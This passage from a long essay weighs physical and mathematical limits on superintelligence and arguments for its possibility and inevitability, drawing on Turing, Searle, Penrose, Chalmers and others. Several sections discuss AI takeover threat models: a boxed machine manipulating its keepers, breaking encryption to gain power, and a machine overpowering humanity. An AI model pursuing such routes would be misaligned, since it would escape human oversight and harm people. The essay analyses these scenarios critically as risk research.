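The result is a hard limit on what intelligence can achieve, but it doesn't stop a machine from buying more chips or finding a way to reach its goal that needs fewer matrix multiplications.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos would prevent any machine from predicting the future with certainty. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring the present soon makes the forecast useless, even if the laws are exact and the machine has unlimited computing power. On this argument, no machine could match the intellect that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, to which "nothing would be uncertain" because it knew every force in nature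 and the position of every particle.

Pinball is a simple example. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round disk on the table. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5^12, or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom (a ten-billionth of a metre) grows to more than two centimetres. That is about the size of a disk, and nobody can predict where the ball will go next.

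Better instruments help remarkably little. If errors double in a time T, a forecast that starts with an error e and becomes useless at an error E lasts for

T × log₂(E/e)

Making the initial error e a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by T × log₂(1000), or about ten doubling times, however long it lasted before. For the pinball, that adds about four bounces. The error can't be reduced forever, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing both a particle's position and momentum exactly at once.

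Heninger and Johnson put the limit for weather simulations at about ten days, after which they do worse than a guess based on local climate records. Others say two weeks. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. Another page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), argues that chaos makes some stories about a machine locked in a box very hard to believe. In these stories, the machine says something that slightly alters your tone of voice to the next person you meet, and this sets off a chain of events that the machine has foreseen to the end.

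Unpredictability is less of an obstacle to cruder plans. A thermostat keeps a house warm all winter without forecasting the weather, because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it before errors can grow. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that a sensible agent avoids situations that would require genius. Another, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, points out that good plans don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Casinos make money without knowing where any ball will land, and Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable.

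Chaos also limits everyone's predictions. If neither side in a conflict can forecast the weather a month ahead, neither gains from the other's ignorance, and the outcome depends on other factors.

### Light, heat and energy

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, or ten centimetres during one tick of a three-gigahertz processor. The parts of a fast computer therefore have to be close together or spend much of their time waiting for signals. A message from Earth to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, so a mind spread across the two planets would face long delays whenever its parts communicated.

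Computing also takes energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. At that price, the brain's 20 watts would pay for 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Strictly, the limit applies only to erasing. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle calculate without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards.

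Quantum physics sets a more basic limit, because a system needs energy to change quickly from one state to another. The mathematician Hans Bremermann estimated in 1962 that no computer can process more than about 10^47 bits a second for each gram of its mass. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that an ideal one-kilogram computer could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second if it turned all its mass into energy for computing. It would run at a temperature far above that of the centre of the sun. Lloyd later estimated that the observable universe could have performed no more than about 10^120 operations since the big bang.

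Exponential growth soon exceeds even these enormous numbers. A puzzle with 400 switches has about 2.6 × 10^120 settings, so a computer made of the entire universe, running since the beginning of time, could not have tried them all. A quantum computer would need only about the square root of that number of attempts, but this only raises the limit from 400 switches to 800. Trying every setting is therefore hopeless for any machine once a puzzle is moderately large, and any solution within reach has to be found by using the structure of the problem.

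### From intelligence to power

These limits protect humanity only if a machine would reach them before it could overpower us. The argument that it could overpower us first starts from the claim that intelligence brings power. In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom said that intelligence explains people's power over other animals, so machines that exceeded human intelligence "could be very powerful relative to us". His example was gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do.

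In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the essayist Mike Brock objects that this comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which abilities would make people helpless. It moves from being better at some tasks to being smarter in general to being able to rule, and the word "smarter" obscures the fact that these are separate claims. Someone who makes the argument should say what the machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who resist.

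This demand is reasonable, and the example of the gorillas doesn't meet it. An unarmed person who meets a gorilla in a forest is the weaker of the two. Humans with brains about as large as ours lived for a couple of hundred thousand years before they had much control over anything, and they gained it mostly by accumulating tools, knowledge and ways of cooperating in large numbers. Individual intelligence was necessary for that but clearly not sufficient. This history is not very reassuring, however, because an AI doesn't have to repeat it. It can start with most of what people have written down, and, as Bostrom noted in 2003, copying the AI would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware.

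Bostrom's 2003 paper says more about mechanism than the interview. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans combined, and would soon develop any technology we can already foresee. His main example was molecular manufacturing, or building objects atom by atom, which he thought would lead to very powerful computers, advanced weapons, self-reproducing space probes and fine control over human moods and motives. A machine that had all this could certainly overpower us. But Bostrom assumes that such technologies are feasible and that the machine could build them before anyone stopped it, and Brock wants these steps explained.

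Codebreaking is a more convincing example, since it needs no factory. Much modern encryption depends on nobody having a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. Someone who found one by thought alone could read other people's messages and forge the digital signatures that authorise payments and software. Aaronson expects some algorithms AI is now discovering to break ciphers in current use, and is "virtually certain" that AI companies have at least one major unpublished discovery in this area. Basu and Sabin report that no AI has yet publicly broken a widely used modern cipher. They add that many organisations don't know which ciphers they depend on, and that replacing them can mean replacing physical equipment.

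Even so, an attacker who could read everybody's email would not be able to rule the world by that alone. People could unplug machines, go back to using paper, and fight back. Codebreaking shows how intelligence can produce a sudden advantage, but not that the advantage would be decisive.

### Experiments and other bottlenecks

On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. Somebody has to do experiments, and living cells take days, months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving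 something out, and researchers then have to check that the missing part didn't matter.

Kelly is right about cells. A machine could run a thousand ten-year trials side by side, and it would still wait ten years for the results. But the remark about physics goes too far. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. They already had the data and were missing the idea. How often this is true must vary a great deal between subjects. Mathematics needs no laboratory, which is probably one reason AI has advanced so quickly there.

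Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to be more systematic in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much extra output a farm would get from one more worker or one more field, and Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. He listed five things that can limit the returns:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, machinery and people
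- a shortage of data, as in particle physics
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, especially chaotic ones
- constraints that people impose, such as laws, and their reluctance to change their habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei expected most of these bottlenecks to matter less over time, because an intelligent system could design faster experiments, build better instruments to collect the missing data, or find legal ways around an obstacle. The laws of physics were the only limit it could never get around. He guessed that powerful AI would achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise have done in fifty to a hundred. This is a guess from someone who sells AI, but it is interesting because, after allowing for the bottlenecks, he expected a speed-up of about ten times, which is far from infinite.

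### Diminishing returns to intelligence

If each addition to intelligence achieves less than the one before, a machine might be far more intelligent than people but only slightly more effective. The writer Richard Hanania defended a similar idea in an article. In the email discussion with Pinker that followed, he suggested that arguments about the g factor had primed people to accept the linear model of intelligence. That model makes it natural to assume that power keeps rising with intelligence.

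Pinker's remark to Aaronson about scientific theories puts the idea in mathematical terms. If the number of possible theories doubles with each additional bit of length, a search that is a thousand times faster reaches theories only ten bits longer in the same time. Many of the limits above are similar, in that a large increase in speed brings only a small gain.

| Task | What becomes 1,000 times better | Gain |
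|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices in n^2.25 steps | Speed | Matrices about 22 times as wide |
| Trying every setting of a row of switches | Speed | 10 more switches |
| The same with a quantum computer | Speed | 20 more switches |
| Trying every possible theory, shortest first | Speed | Theories 10 bits longer |
| Forecasting a chaotic system | Precision of measurement | 10 more error-doubling times |

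Only the top row describes a tractable problem. There, the improvement multiplies the problem size the machine can handle, while in the other rows it adds only a fixed amount.

However, most of the table describes machines that gain speed or precision but not insight. A more intelligent machine would presumably also be better at finding shortcuts, the talent Aaronson credited to his simulated Einstein. Nobody has a formula for how much that would help. Diminishing returns are certain for brute force and chaotic forecasting, but only a conjecture for intelligence in general.

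Even with diminishing returns, a modest gain can be enough to win a contest. Suppose that each doubling of a chess program's speed adds 60 points to its rating. Making the program a thousand times faster then adds only about 600 points, but under the standard rating formula, it can expect to score about 97% against the slower version.

### How far above us the limits are

Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence lies far above us. Perhaps people are already at or near it. They are for some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on a careful human. Weather forecasters may also be within a few days of the furthest ahead that anyone could predict.

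It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were, in general, near the limit of what is possible. *The Problem* (2024) gives several reasons. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. Evolution did not shape the brain for science, and people are very bad at basic parts of it such as mental arithmetic. Brain size is also constrained in a way that data centres are not, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can't widen much without making it harder for the mother to walk. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, although computers still use far more energy than brains do. This figure shows spare capacity in the hardware, but it doesn't predict how clever a machine will be, because switching speed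 is not the same as speed of thought.

The physical limits leave even more room for machines to outperform the brain. A fast nerve signal travels at about 100 metres a second and takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross the brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a signal could cross a computer of that width as quickly as a nerve signal crosses the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does. Lloyd's ideal computer is more than 10^35 times faster than that. Nobody will build it, but a machine a billion billion billion times slower would still have hundreds of millions of times the brain's computing power.

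*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* therefore accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would prevent a machine from outsmarting humanity and taking over. The same reply applies to the other limits, because people can't solve the halting problem, multiply matrices in fewer steps than the minimum, or send messages faster than light either. A conqueror only needs to be stronger than the opposition, and armies have conquered throughout history without being able to forecast the weather. Neither mathematics nor physics rules out a machine doing the same to all of humanity. Whether it could would depend on how much it could achieve with what it had, how quickly people noticed, and what machines they had on their own side.

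## Arguments that a superhuman machine is possible

Physics and mathematics leave room for machines far more capable than people, but that alone doesn't show that anyone could make one. The main argument that somebody could starts from the fact that nature has already produced intelligent things, namely people. It has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. The brain produces general intelligence, at least in the loose sense of an ability to reach many kinds of goals in many surroundings.
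3. A machine can imitate such a physical system, or match what it does by other means.
4. Nothing makes the human level a ceiling.

If the first three premises are true, a machine as intelligent as a person is possible. The fourth extends this to more intelligent machines. The conclusion is only that the laws of nature permit such a machine. We can't infer from it what the machine would cost or when one might be built.

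Some sceptics accept much of this. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, mocks people who fear an AI takeover. But Cegłowski readily accepts that the brain is ordinary matter, and he knows of no physical law that caps intelligence at the human level.

### Turing and the imitation of brains

The argument depends most on its third premise, and Turing made the classic case for it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights in one of the three positions. A table with six entries, one for each combination of wheel position and lever setting, is enough to predict everything the wheel will do, so a digital computer that stores the table can imitate the wheel. With enough memory and speed, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves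 between a finite number of distinct states.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from May 1951, Turing argued that if brains are a sort of machine, a digital computer with the right program will behave like a brain. He said that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. The brain must be more like a calculator than a bulldozer, since a computer can print answers but can't move earth. The computer must have enough memory. It must also be possible in principle to calculate what a brain will do, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum uncertainty.

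Memory has turned out to be a minor problem, although Turing's estimate was low. He thought imitating a human brain would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, which stored about 165,000 bits. A hundred times that is about two megabytes. LeCun's figure for the brain's synapses, 3.2 × 10^15 bits, is about 200 million times larger, but even that would fit on twenty 20-terabyte hard disks.

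Eddington's objection is more serious, but it sets too high a standard for the machine. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If brains are that sensitive to small changes, no computer could predict exactly what a particular person will say next Tuesday. But nobody can predict that now, including the person, and intelligence doesn't depend on it. The machine only has to act as an intelligent person might. Turing suggested that it could use a roulette wheel or a supply of radium if it needed to be unpredictable.

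Turing thought the wisest criticism was that nobody knew how to write the program. He compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The author would have too little paper, and wouldn't know what to write even with enough.

### Copying a brain

One way to write an intelligent program would be to copy a brain. In whole-brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, work out how each neuron affects the others, and simulate the entire network. They wouldn't need to know why the network was intelligent.

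Research on small animals gives some idea of how hard it is to emulate a brain. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Thirty years later nobody could reproduce all the worm's behaviour from it, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. In 2024 a large team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simulation based on it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. That is a long way from emulating a person, whose brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Still, the failures so far seem to come from missing measurements, and researchers have found no sign that neurons do something a computer can't calculate.

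Emulation would satisfy the third premise, but it isn't the only way to do so. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, distinguishes emulation, which goes through the same steps as the original, from simulation, which only has to get the same results. For example, two programs can alphabetize a list of names by quite different methods. Most AI researchers want only the results. Human intelligence also covers a range, so a machine anywhere within that range would count as human-level.

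### Evolution without foresight

Evolution provides a separate argument for the third premise. It produced human intelligence without a plan, by preserving random variations that led to more offspring. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that if such a mindless process could do this, people should eventually be able to as well. Engineers can plan ahead, discard a bad design and start again, and borrow from what has already evolved.

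However, evolution had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms to experiment on, and human intelligence may also have been the result of extreme luck. Our own existence doesn't show how likely intelligence was to evolve, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on every habitable planet or on one in a trillion. Octopuses and crows are both good at solving problems, and their last common ancestor was a simple creature that lived more than 500 million years ago, so some of the steps towards intelligence have probably happened more than once, but only one lineage reached the human level.

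The role of luck in the evolution of intelligence is more relevant to how hard intelligence is to find than to whether a machine could have it. Something very unlikely to happen by chance can still be fairly easy to repeat once someone has seen the result. AI developers also have a head start that evolution lacked. On an October 2023 panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, because humanity had spent decades building up a store of knowledge that AI developers could simply draw on.

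### Why the human level isn't a ceiling

The arguments so far support only the possibility of a machine at the human level. A superhuman machine also requires the fourth premise, and the best support for it is that the circumstances in which the human brain evolved limited its abilities. Aaronson mentioned three of these limits to Pinker: the narrow birth canal, the need to move around, and a severe shortage of energy.

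A data centre doesn't have to be born or carried around, and one that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Size and power don't guarantee intelligence, since elephants have bigger brains than we do, but these differences remove one reason to think machines must stop where evolution did. Cegłowski makes a similar point about speed. A motorcycle can outrun a cheetah, though people before the industrial age might have thought nothing could. Evolution could produce motorcycles only by first producing people to build them. He adds that the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as we are, and that nobody knows how to find out.

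Aaronson concluded that someone who believes the mind is physical can't rule out the physical possibility of machines that do everything important much better than people. They can still predict that nobody will build one for thousands of years. This seems right, though not knowing of a limit doesn't prove there isn't one.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, expects machines to surpass us because he suspects that digital networks are "probably just a better form of intelligence", one that couldn't evolve because it takes so much energy. For fifty years he had believed that AI would work better if it were more like the brain. He told the CBMM panel that he changed his mind in the spring of 2023, while thinking about how to make computers use less energy.

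Digital networks have an advantage over brains because they can be copied. Each brain's neurons behave differently, so the connection strengths that work in one brain would be useless in another. Digital chips use extra energy to make every part behave exactly as designed, so any number of copies of a network can run identically. A thousand copies can each train on different material and calculate how their connection strengths should change. They then average the changes and all apply the result, so each copy benefits from what the others have learned.

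People have to put what they know into words, which is much slower than copying a network's connections directly from one computer to another. Hinton estimated that ChatGPT had about a trillion connections (Lambert, 2023, *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*). At 16 bits each, they would take up 16 trillion bits. Linguists have estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, so reading out the whole network would take some 13,000 years. The comparison is rough, because a good explanation leaves out most of the detail.

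Hinton's argument shows how a machine could know far more than any person, but not that it would have deeper insights. Pietro Perona of Caltech, who was on the same panel, agreed that sharing gives machines an unfair advantage. He also thought no machine at the time came close to even "a lousy biologist" at planning and interpreting an experiment.

### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the third premise in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. A learner driver might change gear at a speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver does it by feel and couldn't explain exactly how. A program made of explicit rules would also need further rules for deciding which ones matter in a given situation, then more rules for applying those, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they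 have bodies, needs and long familiarity with the world.

This was a good criticism of the AI of the time, which mostly relied on rules that programmers had written, but it doesn't apply to every machine. In 1950 Turing had distinguished between rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, and laws of behaviour, such as the fact that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A skilled driver may not be following any rules of conduct, but the driver's neurons still obey the laws of physics. Similarly, neural networks learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, so nobody has to write down the rules.

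Programs have since learned to recognise faces, play Go and drive taxis, which bears directly on this objection because nobody could have spelled out those skills for them.

The remaining part of the objection is that real understanding requires a body. LeCun has argued that a system must act on the world to understand it. Hinton told Lambert that this is "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. Perona's version is more persuasive, because he said only that machines need to do experiments to learn about causes. But this would apply only to machines that have no way to act, and engineers can connect a computer to a robot or a laboratory.

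### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is probably the best-known argument against thinking computers. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an enormous rule book. People outside pass questions in Chinese through a slot. The person looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the reply it prescribes, and passes it back. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are dealing with a fluent speaker, yet the person doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since a computer only does what the person in the room does.

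A common reply is that the person is one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. The story also understates how long the work would take. A network with a trillion connections does roughly one multiplication and one addition per connection to produce a word. Doing one of these operations a second, the person would need about 63,000 years for each word. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about what such a room could understand, though it doesn't refute Searle.

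The dispute makes little difference to whether a superhuman machine is possible. Searle's story assumes that the answers are as good as a fluent speaker's, so it can't show that a machine would perform badly. The story also concerns only programs, not machines in general. Rapaport notes that Searle called our bodies and brains machines. Searle thought that a machine needs the right physical powers to think, and that the right program doesn't provide them.

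For the same reason, no performance by an AI could prove Searle wrong. But an AI's performance does count against people who use his argument to predict that machines will remain limited because they don't really understand anything. A machine that can do a task either has the understanding the task requires or doesn't need any. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, adds that an imitation is sometimes the real thing. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a computer that composes in the style of Bach writes real music, even if the music is bad.

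### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a machine, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that searching faster for a proof doesn't help, because no proof exists under those axioms.

For any such system F, Gödel's method produces a sentence G that in effect means "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that G is true even though F can't prove it, so no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a more elaborate version, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. He argued that if he were F, he could work out that G is true, which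 F can't do, so he is not F.

The argument is weak because we know G is true only if we know F is consistent. F can prove that G follows from F's consistency, but it can't prove that it is consistent. Mathematicians may be confident that a simple system is consistent, but nobody could be confident about one that contained all of a real person's beliefs and mistakes. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made fun of the argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that hardly shows that Lucas is inferior to everyone else. Turing had already argued in 1950 that such theorems establish limits on machines but don't show that the human intellect is free of similar limits.

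*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a narrower result, that an AI that never gives a wrong answer but may decline to answer can't answer some questions that a person can. In a simplified version of the idea, a programmer writes a program like Contrary, from the proof about the halting problem. The program asks the AI whether the program itself will ever stop, then does the opposite of the answer, or stops if the AI declines. Either answer would be wrong, so the AI must decline. A person who trusts the AI never to be wrong can work this out and correctly answer that the program stops. But a second AI could do the same, and the result doesn't apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do.

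Penrose also suggested that the brain uses unknown physics that no computer could calculate. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, observes that on this view thinking might still be a computational process in some sense, though not one a Turing machine could carry out. If Penrose were right, the third premise would be false for every ordinary computer, but engineers might still build another kind of machine that used the same physics. Few neuroscientists accept his suggestion.

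The AI proofs of 2026 show that machines can do outstanding mathematics without the special insight that Lucas and Penrose attribute to people. The proofs don't refute Lucas or Penrose, because a machine can find a proof within a set of axioms without recognizing truths that those axioms can't prove.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. According to Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. This would require a mathematical model that can predict how the brain will behave. Because the brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems accurately enough, they conclude that AGI is impossible.

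Rapaport replies that "nobody can" might mean either that no method known today is good enough or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith mostly give evidence for the first, but their conclusion depends on the second. They offer no proof like the one that the halting problem is unsolvable, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that somebody had solved it. Instead they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Their argument therefore shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

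Rapaport also denies that AGI needs such an accurate model. People get by with very incomplete ideas of the world. A self-driving car, for example, can be better than a human driver without being perfectly safe, as long as it has fewer serious accidents.

Landgrebe and Smith object that even an approximate model will fail because its errors grow exponentially. That would matter if the aim were to predict what one particular brain will do. After a couple of weeks, a weather simulation no longer matches the real weather, but it still produces realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated person might soon behave differently from the original but be just as intelligent.

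Landgrebe and Smith mean their argument to cover every machine, but much of their evidence concerns machine learning, where AI's performance has counted against them. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network that could respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Their book came out in 2022, the same year as ChatGPT. People now have long conversations with chatbots on almost any subject, though the chatbots still make mistakes, as people do.

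### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle think as people do. They think this is of little use, because people can't build such a machine in practice by machine learning, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Their proof is supposed to show that learning to behave like a human is intractable.

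They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B is in B_s. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it mustn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time might be good enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time.

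The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It involves strings of bits, each with the label 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did better than chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Since that would be a fast way to solve an intractable problem, van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists. (Like most such results, this depends on widely believed but unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.)

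Guerzhoy (2024) points out a flaw in the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The definition is about human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on any data a fast program could generate, including the output of codes designed to look random. A method could learn well from people without being able to break codes. The proof therefore shows only that no method can efficiently learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Critics of AGI who cite the no-free-lunch theorem make a similar mistake by treating real problems as if they could be anything at all.

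Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers can already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, every step still holds. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to label those photographs well. The proof would even imply that learning to tell light pictures from dark ones is intractable. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn, even for a learner whose biases suit it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn.

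Such theorems can be a poor guide to what works in practice. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples is as hard as any problem in NP. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) stresses that this result concerns the worst case. Engineers routinely train networks with billions of connections because the examples they care about are not the worst ones.

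AI's performance also conflicts with what van Rooij and colleagues conclude. They write that existing systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, which is only to do slightly better than chance. In a 2020 test, GPT-3 supplied the missing last word of about 76% of passages, with tens of thousands of words to choose from. The researchers could reply that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, and that stricter tests show how unlike people these systems are. But the situations people face are of limited size, and the theorem doesn't establish at what size learning requires too much computation.

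Guerzhoy also cites the existence of people against claims that producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process. If it were, he says, either P = NP or the appearance of human beings on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. This doesn't quite follow, because evolution solved the problem only once, for brains of one size, and a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in some cases. Still, anyone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly produce intelligence has to explain how humans came to exist.

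Even a sound version of the proof would apply only to learning from examples of human behaviour. It wouldn't rule out copying a brain from a scan, and a machine doesn't have to behave like a person to outperform one. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

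## Arguments that superhuman AI is inevitable

Some researchers think superhuman AI is inevitable. The weaker version of this view is that it will come if research continues, and the stronger version is that it will come whatever people choose.

Four common arguments appeal to machines that improve machines, the growth of computing power, competition, and evolution. The first two can support only the weaker view, because they depend on people continuing to build AI. The stronger view also requires an explanation of why people couldn't stop, which the arguments from competition and evolution try to provide.

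### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But he didn't treat the machine itself as a certainty. He wrote in the same paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was urging people to build it, which would have little point if they were bound to build it anyway.

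*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument in steps. It defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

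It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Chalmers also qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or simple lack of interest. He therefore claims only that superhuman AI will arrive if no defeater prevents it. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might realise that creating a successor wasn't in its own interest.

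The argument for step 1 is the one from brains and evolution in the last section. Step 2 depends on whether the method people first use to make AI is easy to improve. Copying a brain more accurately would at best produce an AI as clever as the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expected them to reach AI that way or to find an easily improved method soon afterwards.

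Step 3 is Good's argument. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained, in an article for the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but it relies on a single scale of intelligence, an idea pluralists reject. Chalmers has a good reply, which is that the argument needs only one ability that helps a machine create machines with more of the same ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they correlate with programming ability.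 How strongly they correlate is an open question, and Chalmers found a correlation easier to believe in for science than for happiness.

### When gains grow and when they shrink

A toy model shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. Suppose people have an ability of 100 and build a machine with an ability of 110, a gain of 10 points. That machine designs the next one, and so on, with each gain a fixed multiple r of the gain before. After n generations the ability is

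100 + 10 × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

except when r is exactly 1, in which case every generation simply adds 10.

| Multiple r | After 2 generations | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 115 | 120 | 120 | 120 | Levels off at 120 |
| 0.9 | 119 | 165 | 188 | 199 | Levels off at 200 |
| 1 | 120 | 200 | 300 | 600 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 121 | 259 | 673 | 11,739 | Runs away |

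Suppose human ability is 100 points, the first machine scores 110, and each later gain is r times the previous gain. If r is 1.1, each machine is 10% better than the one before, as the proportionality thesis holds. If superintelligence means 100 times human ability, it then arrives in the 49th generation. If r is 0.9, it never arrives, because ability levels off at twice the human level. After two generations the scores are 121 and 119, so early progress is a poor guide to whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

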